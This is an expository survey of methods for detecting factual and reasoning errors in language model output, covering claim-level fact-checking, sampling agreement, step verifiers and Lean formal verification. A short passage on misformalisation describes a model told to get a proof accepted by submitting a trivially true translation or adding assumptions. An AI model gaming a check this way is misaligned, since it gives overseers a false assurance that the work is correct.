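Checking claims one at a time can miss an error in how they fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography that says Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to another Dick Hanley, known for American football. Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men, so the biography's FActScore is 100%. Rewriting each claim to make sense alone doesn't help, because "Dick Hanley died in 1970" already does.

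Chiang and Lee's D-FActScore groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, then checks every claim in the group against only the Wikipedia page that best matches the group. In human evaluations of biographies of people with shared names, two open models scored 8% to 16% lower on D-FActScore than on FActScore.

The order of events can mislead in a similar way. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, rearranged events from summaries of books and television episodes and had a model write new stories from them. In one original, Mike is violent, then he and Amy break up and she goes out with John. Moving the outing to the start makes it look like the cause of the violence.

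FActScore did no better than chance at separating the correct summaries from the rearranged ones, with an AUROC of 0.50. GPT-4o-mini did better by comparing the whole summary with the source, but reached only 0.64. Zheng and colleagues' method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as the individual facts, and it beat earlier claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. The evaluators had the full source text in this test, so better retrieval would not have fixed the problem.

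### Bad sources and shared misconceptions

An outdated passage can support a false claim. For example, an old article would confirm that Messi plays for Barcelona. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its judge sometimes accepted outdated or ambiguous evidence. The remedy is to search for Messi's current club and compare the dates of the passages.

Reference works also contain mistakes. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page that credited a director's debut film with one award in a table but several in the text. Citations in an answer don't guarantee that its claims are supported. PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

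The judge may also have learned the same falsehood as the model it checks. *SAGE* (2025) had GPT-3.5 grade its own answers to AmbigQA. It rated 81% of them correct without search and 64% with search, which is close to the 0.63 the answers scored against reference answers. Unlike Tan and colleagues' second model, which can contribute only what its hidden states contain, a retrieved passage can correct an error that both models share.

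A judge could still rely on its memory instead of the passage. One precaution is to accept a verdict only if the judge can cite a passage that supports it. Pavlíček and colleagues applied this rule and three others. With the small stores, the rules together changed 24 verdicts to "not enough information". Ten of those verdicts had been right, and only five of the changes corrected a mistake. Most of the harm came from a rule about claims that report what someone said, which misfired on a claim containing the word "states".

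### What a factual error rate includes

Developers can also measure factual errors with short questions that have known answers. Amatya and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA. It answered 3.4% correctly, declined 81.2% and got the other 15.4% wrong. After training with FAITH, a method meant to improve factuality, it answered 4.9% correctly. That would look like an improvement if developers measured only accuracy, but the trained model never declined, so its error rate rose to 95.1%.

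Scores for long answers depend on how much a model writes. Zhao and colleagues used BAFE to check biographies by GPT-4o and found support for 94.5% of claims when they asked for 100 words, but 90.5% when they asked for 500. They conclude that the model runs out of reliable knowledge as it adds detail. Some of the decline could also come from how BAFE scores claims, since it counts any claim it can't confirm as an error, and obscure details are harder to confirm.

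Neither FActScore nor VeriScore separates invented entities from false claims about real ones. An invented prize and a wrong birth year each count as one unsupported claim. Obeso and colleagues' search-based labels also combine the two. Distinguishing "refuted" from "not enough information" separates them better, because a source can contradict a false birthplace but will usually contain nothing about an invented person. However, a true claim about an obscure person can also lack evidence, and Pavlíček and colleagues' judge often gave a firm verdict when evidence was missing. A checker would have to look up the entity and the claim separately to tell the two errors apart.

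### Choosing which claims to look up

SAFE would take 29 minutes per answer if it checked claims one after another. Checking them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of searches. Semantic entropy needs no search, though Farquhar and colleagues' procedure for biographies generates 18 new answers per claim. A probe adds almost no computation beyond that needed to write the answer. *OpenHalDet* times 16 detectors under the same conditions, but none of them searches for evidence, so it does not directly compare search-based methods with the others.

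*ElementCheck* (2026) describes VeriFastScore, an 8-billion-parameter model that saves time by extracting and judging all of an answer's claims in roughly one pass. It still needs a program to gather the evidence beforehand.

Other designs search for evidence on only some claims. FIRE searches when the judge's confidence falls below a threshold, and *MAD-Fact* reports that this cuts the cost substantially without reducing accuracy. FaStFact also uses confidence to skip searches. But a judge with high confidence that Obama was born in Chicago would not trigger a search, so this filter is weakest on errors that models repeat with confidence. BAFE compares every claim with Wikipedia at least once, but if it marks a false claim as supported at that stage, it never rechecks it.

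A checker can also use its first results to decide whether to gather more evidence. In *Stop or Clarify?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate the risk of stopping and use earlier cases to estimate how much another step is likely to help. Their program gathers more evidence only if the combined score exceeds the cost of the step and a threshold. It had higher average accuracy than the methods they compared it with on three sets of claims, but the SciFact test was too small for a firm conclusion.

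A probe could select the claims instead. Suppose an answer has 100 claims, 20 of them false. Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probe for Llama-3.3-70B caught 72% of errors at a false positive rate of 10%, and their search-based labeller caught 81% at 16%. If those rates applied to claims and the two systems erred independently, the results would be:

| | Look up every claim | Look up only what the probe flags |
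|---|---|---|
| Claims looked up | 100 | 22 |
| False claims caught, out of 20 | 16 | 12 |
| True claims wrongly flagged, out of 80 | 13 | 1 |

Using the probe would eliminate more than three-quarters of the lookups and nearly all the false alarms, but would miss four more errors. The increase in missed errors would probably be larger for associated hallucinations, because Cheang and colleagues' probes often missed them and a lookup can't correct a claim that the probe doesn't flag.

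## Does agreement between sampled answers reveal faulty reasoning?

Familiarity signals can't help with the shop assistant's claim that a 20% cut and a 20% rise cancel out, because it names nothing a model could recognise. A word problem may mention a Janet who sells eggs, but a model doesn't need to know anything about Janet to multiply nine eggs by two dollars. Familiarity signals may catch some errors in questions that combine facts about named people. Low familiarity with the musician Aaron Gillespie might indicate that a model doesn't know his birth date, but it wouldn't show that the model had compared two correct dates the wrong way round.

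A detector for reasoning errors therefore needs another signal. Obeso and colleagues' results on MATH suggest that a probe trained on labelled answers is one option. Another is to have the model solve the same problem several times and compare the answers, since unreliable reasoning should often lead to different ones.

### Voting and scoring

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the standard way of using repeated attempts. Their method has three steps:

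1. The model writes several reasoning traces for the same problem, sampled at a temperature above zero.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each trace and ignores the rest.
3. The program returns the commonest answer.

Taking the most common answer from 40 samples per problem raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a long-outdated Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The baseline was a single reasoning trace written by always choosing the most likely token.

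Wang and colleagues hypothesized that valid solutions agree on the answer more often than faulty ones do, even when they reach it by different routes. If the mistakes are spread over enough different answers, the right answer can win with well under half of the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the right answer has a probability of only 0.3. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for that solution made almost no difference on GSM8K (74.1%), because the model gave all its solutions similar probabilities. The method requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters.

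The same samples can also provide a suspicion score. If n samples include m copies of the commonest answer, then

agreement = m / n

and a detector flags the answer when agreement is low. Voting and scoring rely on different assumptions. Voting works on a question if the right answer is the commonest one. Scoring works across questions if right answers tend to have higher agreement than wrong ones, and it can be useful even where the vote fails.

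### A vote that settles on the wrong answer

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem with probability 0.40, one particular wrong answer with probability 0.45, and each of fifteen other wrong answers with probability 0.01. The table shows how often each of the two leading answers wins the vote if ties are broken at random.

| Samples | Right answer wins | Leading wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|
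| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 10 | 43% | 57% |
| 40 | 37% | 63% |
| 100 | 29% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 96% |

Ten samples are slightly better than one because the vote eliminates the rare answers. With many more samples, the vote almost always returns the wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, which may be true on average across a benchmark but is false for a question like this one.

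The agreement score is more useful here because it settles near 45% as the number of samples grows, so a detector that flags anything below 60% would flag the answer. The score shows that the model's attempts conflict, though not which answer is right. A very small sample can hide the conflict, since three attempts will all give the same answer about 16% of the time.

A misconception is harder to detect when it appears in most of a model's samples. Suppose 95% of the traces treat the 20% rise as cancelling the 20% cut. Ten samples will then all give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the majority vote will almost always be wrong. Agreement will settle near 95%, which gives no warning of the error. Except for the occasional sample with a different answer, this is what Tan and colleagues call a self-consistent error.

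### Right answers from invalid steps

Agreement between answers does not test how the model derived them. If a model reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out both sixes, it may do the same in every sample. Agreement is then 100%, the semantic entropy of the answers is 0 and the majority answer is correct, so none of these measures reveals the invalid step. Striking out both threes in 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. If the model does this in every sample, agreement is again 100%, but the answer is wrong.

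Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 is faulty reasoning, but it gives the correct answer, 1/4. A detector that flagged this error would appear to be wrong on a benchmark that grades only the final answer.

A trace can also look invalid and still support its answer. For example, a model might cancel the sixes in 16/64, write that this isn't allowed, and then divide both numbers by 16 to get 1/4. The first step is wrong, but the derivation is complete without it. Another trace might state that a 20% price cut followed by a 20% rise leaves the price 4% lower, without showing that 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. A reader can easily supply the missing calculation.

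Detours of this kind matter most for reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* that a model may explore and discard several candidate solutions in a single trace. Comparing only final answers avoids penalising a model for this. However, a model can also withdraw a figure and then keep using it, and finding such an error requires examining the steps, as step verifiers do.

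### Agreement in reasoning models

Del and colleagues tested how well agreement predicts wrong answers in three open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. They sampled ten answers to each question in 17 sets, then repeatedly picked two, five or eight of them at random to see how the agreement score improved with more samples. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, and averaged it over the samples that gave the most common answer. A third score was the simple average of agreement and stated confidence.

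The table gives the mean AUROC across the three models. AIME is an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Questions | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples |
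|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| MMLU-Pro, law | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Agreement carries real information about errors, but two samples reveal little of it. With two samples, the answers either match or they don't, so

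AUROC = ½ (1 + a − b)

where a is the share of wrong answers on which the samples disagree and b is the share of right answers on which they disagree. An AUROC of 0.66 means that disagreement was only 32 percentage points more common for wrong answers. Stated confidence can help because it separates questions on which the samples agree equally.

Del and colleagues conclude that agreement performs worse than stated confidence. This holds for their averages in mathematics, other sciences and the humanities, but agreement did better on AIME and in law. The AIME result is uncertain because the set has only 60 problems. For gpt-oss-20b alone, the standard deviation of the eight-sample score was 0.14.

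On average in all three subjects, using both signals with two samples worked better than using either signal alone with eight, though this did not hold for every set of questions. Needing fewer samples is useful because a reasoning model must generate another long trace for each one.

The averages also hide differences between models. On GSM8K with eight samples, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.60 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 0.76 to 0.77 for the other two models. Qwen3-30B-A3B's wrong answers were evidently almost as consistent across samples as its right ones.

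Long reasoning may make agreement less useful. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with high and low reasoning effort and compared the scores at equal numbers of tokens. In mathematics, physics and psychology, agreement was a much weaker signal with high effort. This could be partly because the same number of tokens allows fewer long traces than short ones.

### High agreement and low accuracy

A good AUROC is not enough if a system treats 90% agreement as a 90% chance of being right. The score must then also be calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual share of right answers. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. A program groups answers by their agreement and computes

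ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average agreement in the group|

A value of 0 would be perfect.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which are not reasoning models. The students drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The table shows the results on overlapping sets of GPQA Diamond questions.

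| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer right | ECE | Wrong when agreement is at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.36 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.80 | 52% | 0.30 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 48% |

In each row, the calibration error is close to the average agreement minus the accuracy, so agreement exceeded accuracy at almost every level of agreement. The full-size GPT-4.1 had the largest gap. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its samples agreed, but the majority answer was wrong on nearly half of those questions. Treating high agreement as roughly an even chance of being right could correct for this, but the resulting score would be of little use for deciding which answers to trust. The rank correlation between GPT-4.1's agreement and the correctness of its majority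 answer was only 0.20.

On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested it, even though the students wrote their own prompts, so these errors were not just due to chance in sampling. A few of the questions seem ambiguous or seem to have the wrong reference answer, which would make the model look less accurate than it is.

The students did not record which versions of the models they used, so Ding repeated part of the test with known versions. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than the mini model (0.89 against 0.82), and both had an accuracy of 48%. This test had only 48 questions, too few to confirm that agreement also predicts correctness less well in the larger model.

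Sampled answers can also agree on a letter because of where that option appears in the list. When Ding shuffled the options for the 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority vote stayed with the same content across orders only 35% of the time, and GPT-4.1's did 56% of the time. Both models chose option D less often than chance, whatever it contained. Fifty samples with the options in one order would not reveal such a preference.

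Ding also ran a small test on three Claude models from Anthropic, which reason internally before answering. The test used ten samples for each of the 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached that level of agreement. This suggests that high agreement can be misleading in newer models too, although the sample is too small for a precise comparison.

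Agreement between sampled answers can save computation even if it is a poor measure of whether to trust them. In a simulation with Ding's samples, stopping once enough answers agreed reduced the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without increasing the vote's error rate. The savings come from questions where more samples would not change the result, whether it is right or wrong.

### How a written trace affects the warning signs

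Asking a model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) usually improves its accuracy, but it may make the remaining errors harder to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) first studies this on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities a model gave to the options.

On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, writing a reasoning trace raised the accuracy of the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 55% to 77%. The entropy of its probabilities over the answer options fell by 87%, and the probabilities became worse at detecting wrong answers, with AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.64. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.76. On a science test, the wrong answers the DeepSeek model gave after writing a trace had probabilities about as high as its answers overall.

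One likely reason is that a finished trace largely determines the answer. The total probability of an answer a is

P(a) = Σ P(trace) × P(a | trace)

summed over all the traces the model could write. In the voting example, a trace that has just derived the leading wrong answer may make that answer 99% likely as the next words, although only 45% of traces lead to it. The probability of the answer's tokens reflects the 99%, while drawing new traces reveals the 45%. The AUROC could also fall because reasoning corrects the errors that were easiest to detect and leaves the more stubborn ones.

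Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detectors on factual questions and news summaries, with four models and three ways of prompting for reasoning. The AUROC fell in 440 of 768 combinations, or 57%. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because we would expect about half to fall if reasoning had no effect, and the count doesn't measure the size of the changes.

They say detectors that compare samples are more robust, but the counts only partly support this. SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant did worse in 56 of its 96 combinations, about the same rate as all detectors together. EigenScore, which compares the hidden states of several samples, did worse in 48, and SelfCheckGPT's Prompt variant did worse in 68.

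One of their examples shows how sampling can still help. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model that had reasoned step by step gave a wrong answer, and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. But the correct title, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples in one test and 1 of 20 in another. Ding's results on GPT-4.1 mini also suggest that reasoning need not make agreement less reliable, since the error rate among high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%.

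Token probabilities from the whole trace, rather than the answer alone, can reveal uncertainty about earlier steps. *REWIND* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.75 for average token entropy on MATH500, a set of competition problems. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), the same measure reached 0.71 for Qwen3-14B on 500 GSM8K problems. But response length alone reached 0.85, and adding entropy did not improve the score. Harder problems probably lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes. The finding strengthens the suspicion that length also accounts for part of Obeso and colleagues' score on MATH.

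### Comparing whole traces

Semantic entropy can be applied to reasoning by grouping the sampled traces either by their final answers or by their full meaning. Grouping by final answer gives the same groups used to measure agreement, but the entropy also depends on how the minority answers divide.

Grouping whole traces can separate solutions that differ only in method. One solution to the price problem might give prices of 100, then 80, then 96. Another might multiply 0.8 by 1.2 and never mention a price of 80. Both are valid and conclude that the price has fallen by 4%, but neither text entails everything in the other, so a strict entailment test puts them in different groups. Five valid traces that use five different methods would have an entropy of 1.61 nats, the maximum for five samples, even though their answers all agree.

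*OpenHalDet* compares whole responses this way, using five samples at temperature 1. The table gives the range of AUROC over four open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Lexical similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.55 | 0.66–0.72 |
| SVAMP: elementary arithmetic | 0.50–0.69 | 0.66–0.98 |
| TheoremQA: questions that require a theorem | 0.53–0.62 | 0.64–0.72 |
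| HotpotQA: questions that combine facts from several documents | 0.51–0.63 | 0.50–0.72 |

Semantic entropy was close to chance on GSM8K. Lexical similarity, which measures only how much the wording of the samples overlaps, did clearly better, so the samples contained information that semantic entropy did not capture. None of the benchmark's scores for individual datasets is below 0.5. Some weak detectors should score below that by chance, so the lowest reported scores may be too high.

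The way *OpenHalDet* weights the samples may also contribute. It converts each response's log-probability directly into a weight. If the log-probability is summed over all tokens, it can easily differ by 10 between two long traces, which would give one about 22,000 times the weight of the other. The entropy would then be almost 0 even if the traces reached different answers.

Other tests of semantic entropy on SVAMP report higher scores, 0.75 for a small Llama model in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) and 0.84 in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), so the method doesn't always perform near chance on arithmetic. But the models and procedures differ, so these scores don't show how much of the gap comes from grouping samples by trace instead of by final answer. A direct test would group the same samples both ways and compare the AUROCs.

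Grouping by trace would not detect the faulty reduction of 16/64 either. If every sample strikes out the sixes, all the traces have the same meaning and the entropy is 0. If some samples strike out the sixes and others divide by 16, the entropy rises, but it would rise just as much if the samples used two valid methods.

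## How can the faulty step in a chain of reasoning be found?

Comparing whole traces can show that a model is unsure how to solve a problem, but to find the faulty step, a step verifier judges the steps one at a time. Before building a verifier, researchers have to decide how to divide a trace into steps, what it means for a step to follow from earlier ones, and how to treat a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake.

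### Judging the price example

Suppose a model writes out the shop assistant's reasoning about a 20% cut followed by a 20% rise.

| Step | Follows from the earlier steps? | True? | Error by this point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A price of 100 is cut by 20%. | Given | Yes | No |
| 2. The cut takes off 20 and leaves 80. | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. The 20% rise then adds 20. | No | No | Yes |
| 4. The new price is 80 + 20 = 100. | Yes | No | Yes |
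| 5. The price is back where it started. | Yes | No | Yes |

Step 3 is the faulty one, because 20% of 80 is 16. The assistant's original remark was a single sentence, so a verifier could only have marked all of it wrong. Splitting the reasoning into smaller steps locates the error more exactly. If step 3 were split into "The rise is 20% of the original price" and "20% of 100 is 20", only the first part would be wrong.

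*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from the preceding text. By that definition, steps 4 and 5 are errors too, although the addition in step 4 is correct. Reducing 16/64 by striking out the sixes is also an error because its conclusion, though true, doesn't follow. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses an older definition, under which a step contains a "significant error" if its reasoning is incorrect or if someone must revise it to reach the right solution. Neither definition specifies how much working a step may leave out.

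Most researchers avoid judging whether the steps after a mistake are correct. After a mistake, a model can apply the right process to the wrong numbers, or use a wrong process and reach the right numbers. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that correctness has no clear definition in either case. *AutoPRM* has annotators find the first significant error and marks every later step incorrect. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels prefixes, meaning the question plus all the steps up to some point. Once a prefix contains an error, so does every longer one, as in the last column of the table.

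This rule loses information. If step 4 read "80 + 20 = 110", the trace would contain a second, independent mistake, but its labels would be the same. The rule also works badly for reasoning models, which can correct their own mistakes. A model might write step 3, then replace 20 with 16 and finish with a complete derivation of 96. The prefix rule would still label every later step wrong, including the correction.

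### Learning from human labels

Most step verifiers are language models trained on labels like these. The verifier reads a prefix of the reasoning and outputs the probability that the prefix contains an error. Training moves this probability towards the label. The first step at which the probability crosses a threshold is the suspected error. Researchers call these verifiers process reward models because developers also use their scores as rewards to train other models.

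In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected 1,085,590 step labels from human labellers on 101,599 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained after they removed quality-control items and steps that a labeller could not judge. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, became a standard training set.

About 5% of the labels came from people judging several alternative next steps at each point, which produced a lot of repetition. For the rest, the verifier trained so far ranked several solutions to each problem, and the labellers received the wrong solutions it rated most convincing, as *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes. A wrong solution with a high rating contains a mistake the verifier can't yet detect, so labelling it is more useful for training than labelling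 an obvious mistake.

As a side effect of this choice, most of the solutions in this phase were wrong, though many of their individual steps were right. A verifier trained on them is given few solutions that stay correct to the last line, and could learn to predict an error somewhere. The labels were also imperfect. To join the project, a labeller had to match the reference labels at least 75% of the time, which is a low threshold for a task where one missed step changes every label after it.

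### Learning from what happens next

Math-Shepherd, another method from 2023, needs no human step labels. As *LeanPRM* (2026) summarises it, the method judges a step by whether sampled continuations from that point reach the right answer. In its simplest form, the score is

score = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

Suppose a program has a model finish the price problem eight times from the end of step 2, and seven attempts reach the correct answer, 96. Step 2 then scores 0.875. From the end of step 3, seven attempts end at 100, and in one the model corrects the mistake and reaches 96, so the score falls to 0.125. With a threshold of 0.5, the program labels step 2 valid and step 3 invalid. It needs only the correct final answer to label the whole trace.

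The score, however, measures whether the model can still reach the right answer. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, but it gives the correct value, 1/4, so every continuation will succeed and the step gets a perfect score. Self-correction causes the same problem. If the model corrects the mistake in step 3 in six of eight continuations, the score is 0.75 and the step counts as valid. A looser rule that accepts any step with at least one successful continuation is even worse. If the model recovers only 10% of the time, eight attempts will include a success 57% of the time. Models that are better at repairing their own mistakes therefore produce worse labels under either rule.

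Errors also run the other way. A valid first step in a very hard problem scores 0 if the model never manages to finish.

Later work tries to correct the labels. The prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tells a language model to reread a step together with the text that followed, and to mark the step incorrect if the later text had to correct a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. This should help with mistakes that are later withdrawn. In the example of the struck-out sixes, the later text never corrects the error, so the rereading model has to notice it unaided.

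Step labels can themselves be wrong. In an audit for *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), people checked 450 step labels and changed 46, about 10%. The steps came from writing software tests, so the rate for mathematics could be quite different. The total also doesn't separate bad steps marked good from good steps marked bad.

*LeanPRM* gets its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that takes only ordinary mathematical prose as input. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses no step labels. It starts from a language model's judgements of each step and looks for the first-error position that best fits all of them together. Training on this combined score helped most where the reasoning was complex and the individual judgements were less reliable.

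### Tests that ask for the first wrong step

ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, contains solutions by various language models to problems from four mathematical sources, ranging from the grade-school GSM8K to the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. Each solution comes with the position of its first wrong step or a note that every step is right. A five-step solution therefore has six possible verdicts, so a random guess would be right one time in six.

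The benchmark records accuracy separately for flawed and correct solutions, as *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, and combines the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

Here a is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier correctly identifies the first error, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A verifier that accepts every solution has a = 0 and b = 1, so its F1 is 0.

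| Verifier | First error found (a) | Correct solutions passed (b) | Correct solutions faulted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 80% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Suspicious | 80% | 60% | 40% | 0.69 |

These two imaginary verifiers have the same F1, but one faults twice as many correct solutions as the other. A teacher marking mostly correct homework would want the one that faults fewer. A verifier must also identify the right step to get credit, so one that blamed step 4 of the price example would get none, even though it correctly judged that the argument fails.

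PRMBench, from 2025, compares a verifier's scores with reference labels in categories such as soundness and sensitivity. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* calculates the overall PRMBench score as the ordinary average of two F1 scores, one for flawed solutions and one for correct ones. An ordinary average lowers the score less than a harmonic mean when a verifier does well on only one kind of solution. If half the solutions were correct, a verifier that passed everything would score 0.33 instead of 0. PRMBench takes its material from PRM800K, so the paper left out every verifier trained on that dataset, which could have scored well because it had seen the problems before.

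Both benchmarks consist of math problems, where people can usually agree on whether a step follows from earlier ones. A high score on either is weak evidence that a system can find the faulty step in a legal argument or a medical diagnosis, where a step may be plausible without strictly following.

### What a formal check guarantees

A learned verifier can misjudge a step, but a proof assistant removes that doubt for arguments written in a formal language. Thomas Hales had a strong reason to want one after referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and still could not certify all of it (The Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*).

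Lean is a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research. A user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and a small part of the program called the kernel checks every inference against a few logical rules. Because the kernel could contain a bug, programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

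Lean users can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and can add their own axioms, so a file that runs without errors does not necessarily prove its theorem. *KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks the proofs in statistics papers, accepts a result only if its proof does not depend, directly or indirectly, on a "sorry" or on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. If those conditions hold, the stated theorem follows from its stated assumptions, and no step in the formal proof is faulty.

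This guarantee doesn't depend on anyone reading the steps. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker and expressed full confidence in the proof the next day. No one will ever read the whole proof, but people can read the final statement and the definitions it uses, and the value of the check depends on those.

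Lean's guarantee does not cover the assumptions. If one of them is that Obama was born in Chicago, Lean cannot check it. *KAPPA* handles a similar problem in statistics papers by giving a separate verdict, "verified conditionally", to proofs that rely on a cited lemma or an unproved claim, and by listing those lemmas and claims.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Someone has to translate the claim into Lean before Lean can check it. The shop assistant's claim is false when translated faithfully, but some similar-looking translations are true.

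| Formal statement, for every price p | Provable? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × 1.2 × p = p | No | The rise applies to the reduced price |
| (1 − 0.2 + 0.2) × p = p | Yes | Both percentages apply to the original price |
| If p = 0, then 0.8 × 1.2 × p = p | Yes | The claim holds for goods that cost nothing |

A model told to produce something that Lean accepts could submit the second or third line, and the check would succeed.

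Mistakes like the third line happen in serious projects. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, describe one from a library of results in statistical learning. The theorem concerns a quantity that changes by random increments, each with an expected value of zero given what came before. An early Lean version also required each increment to be known already from the earlier information. An increment that is already known and has an expected value of zero must be zero, so the theorem applied only to quantities that never change. A later correction, with "vacuity" in its title, made each increment known only after it occurs.

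In an exercise that OpenAI published in 2022, a one-letter error made a condition define the function f instead of g. Polu (2022) acknowledged that this made the problem much easier, and added that the proof was still valid for the statement as written.

In *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts in mathematical optimisation compared 494 machine-made Lean statements with the 20 papers they came from. Lean had accepted a proof of every statement, but 21 of them, about 4%, did not preserve the meaning of the source. The system could revise a statement while trying to prove it, which creates a risk that it will add an assumption to make the proof work.

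People make these mistakes as well. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes translating 50 theorems by hand, reviewing the translations, and then having Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search them for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In another seven cases, the source paper had left out an assumption, mostly a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The same work reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections by October 2026. One statement can need several corrections, so this count is not an error rate.

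Qiu and colleagues tested whether models can detect when a formal statement in Lean departs from its source claim. They collected 197 statements from 18 Lean projects, each with its source claim and the definitions needed to interpret it. Of these, 110 departed from the source. The best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time, with an F1 of 0.844 for detecting mismatches. These figures work out to 92 of the 110 mismatches caught and 16 of the 87 faithful statements (18%) wrongly flagged. A model that always answered "mismatch" would have been right 56% of the time.

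The score is hard to interpret for two reasons. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote the initial labels, and a human annotator decided only the cases where GPT-6 Astra was unsure, so the two models may share mistakes that the test counts as correct answers. The labels also count a theorem stronger than the source as a mismatch, even though a stronger theorem is fine for a reader who only wants to know whether the original is true.

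### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts for mathematicians to check. An unreleased model had written them, and they were grouped into 372 families of results. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that, according to the company's notes, roughly 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others, Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it. This fits the prefix rule, since everything built on the faulty step also failed. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it,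 while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

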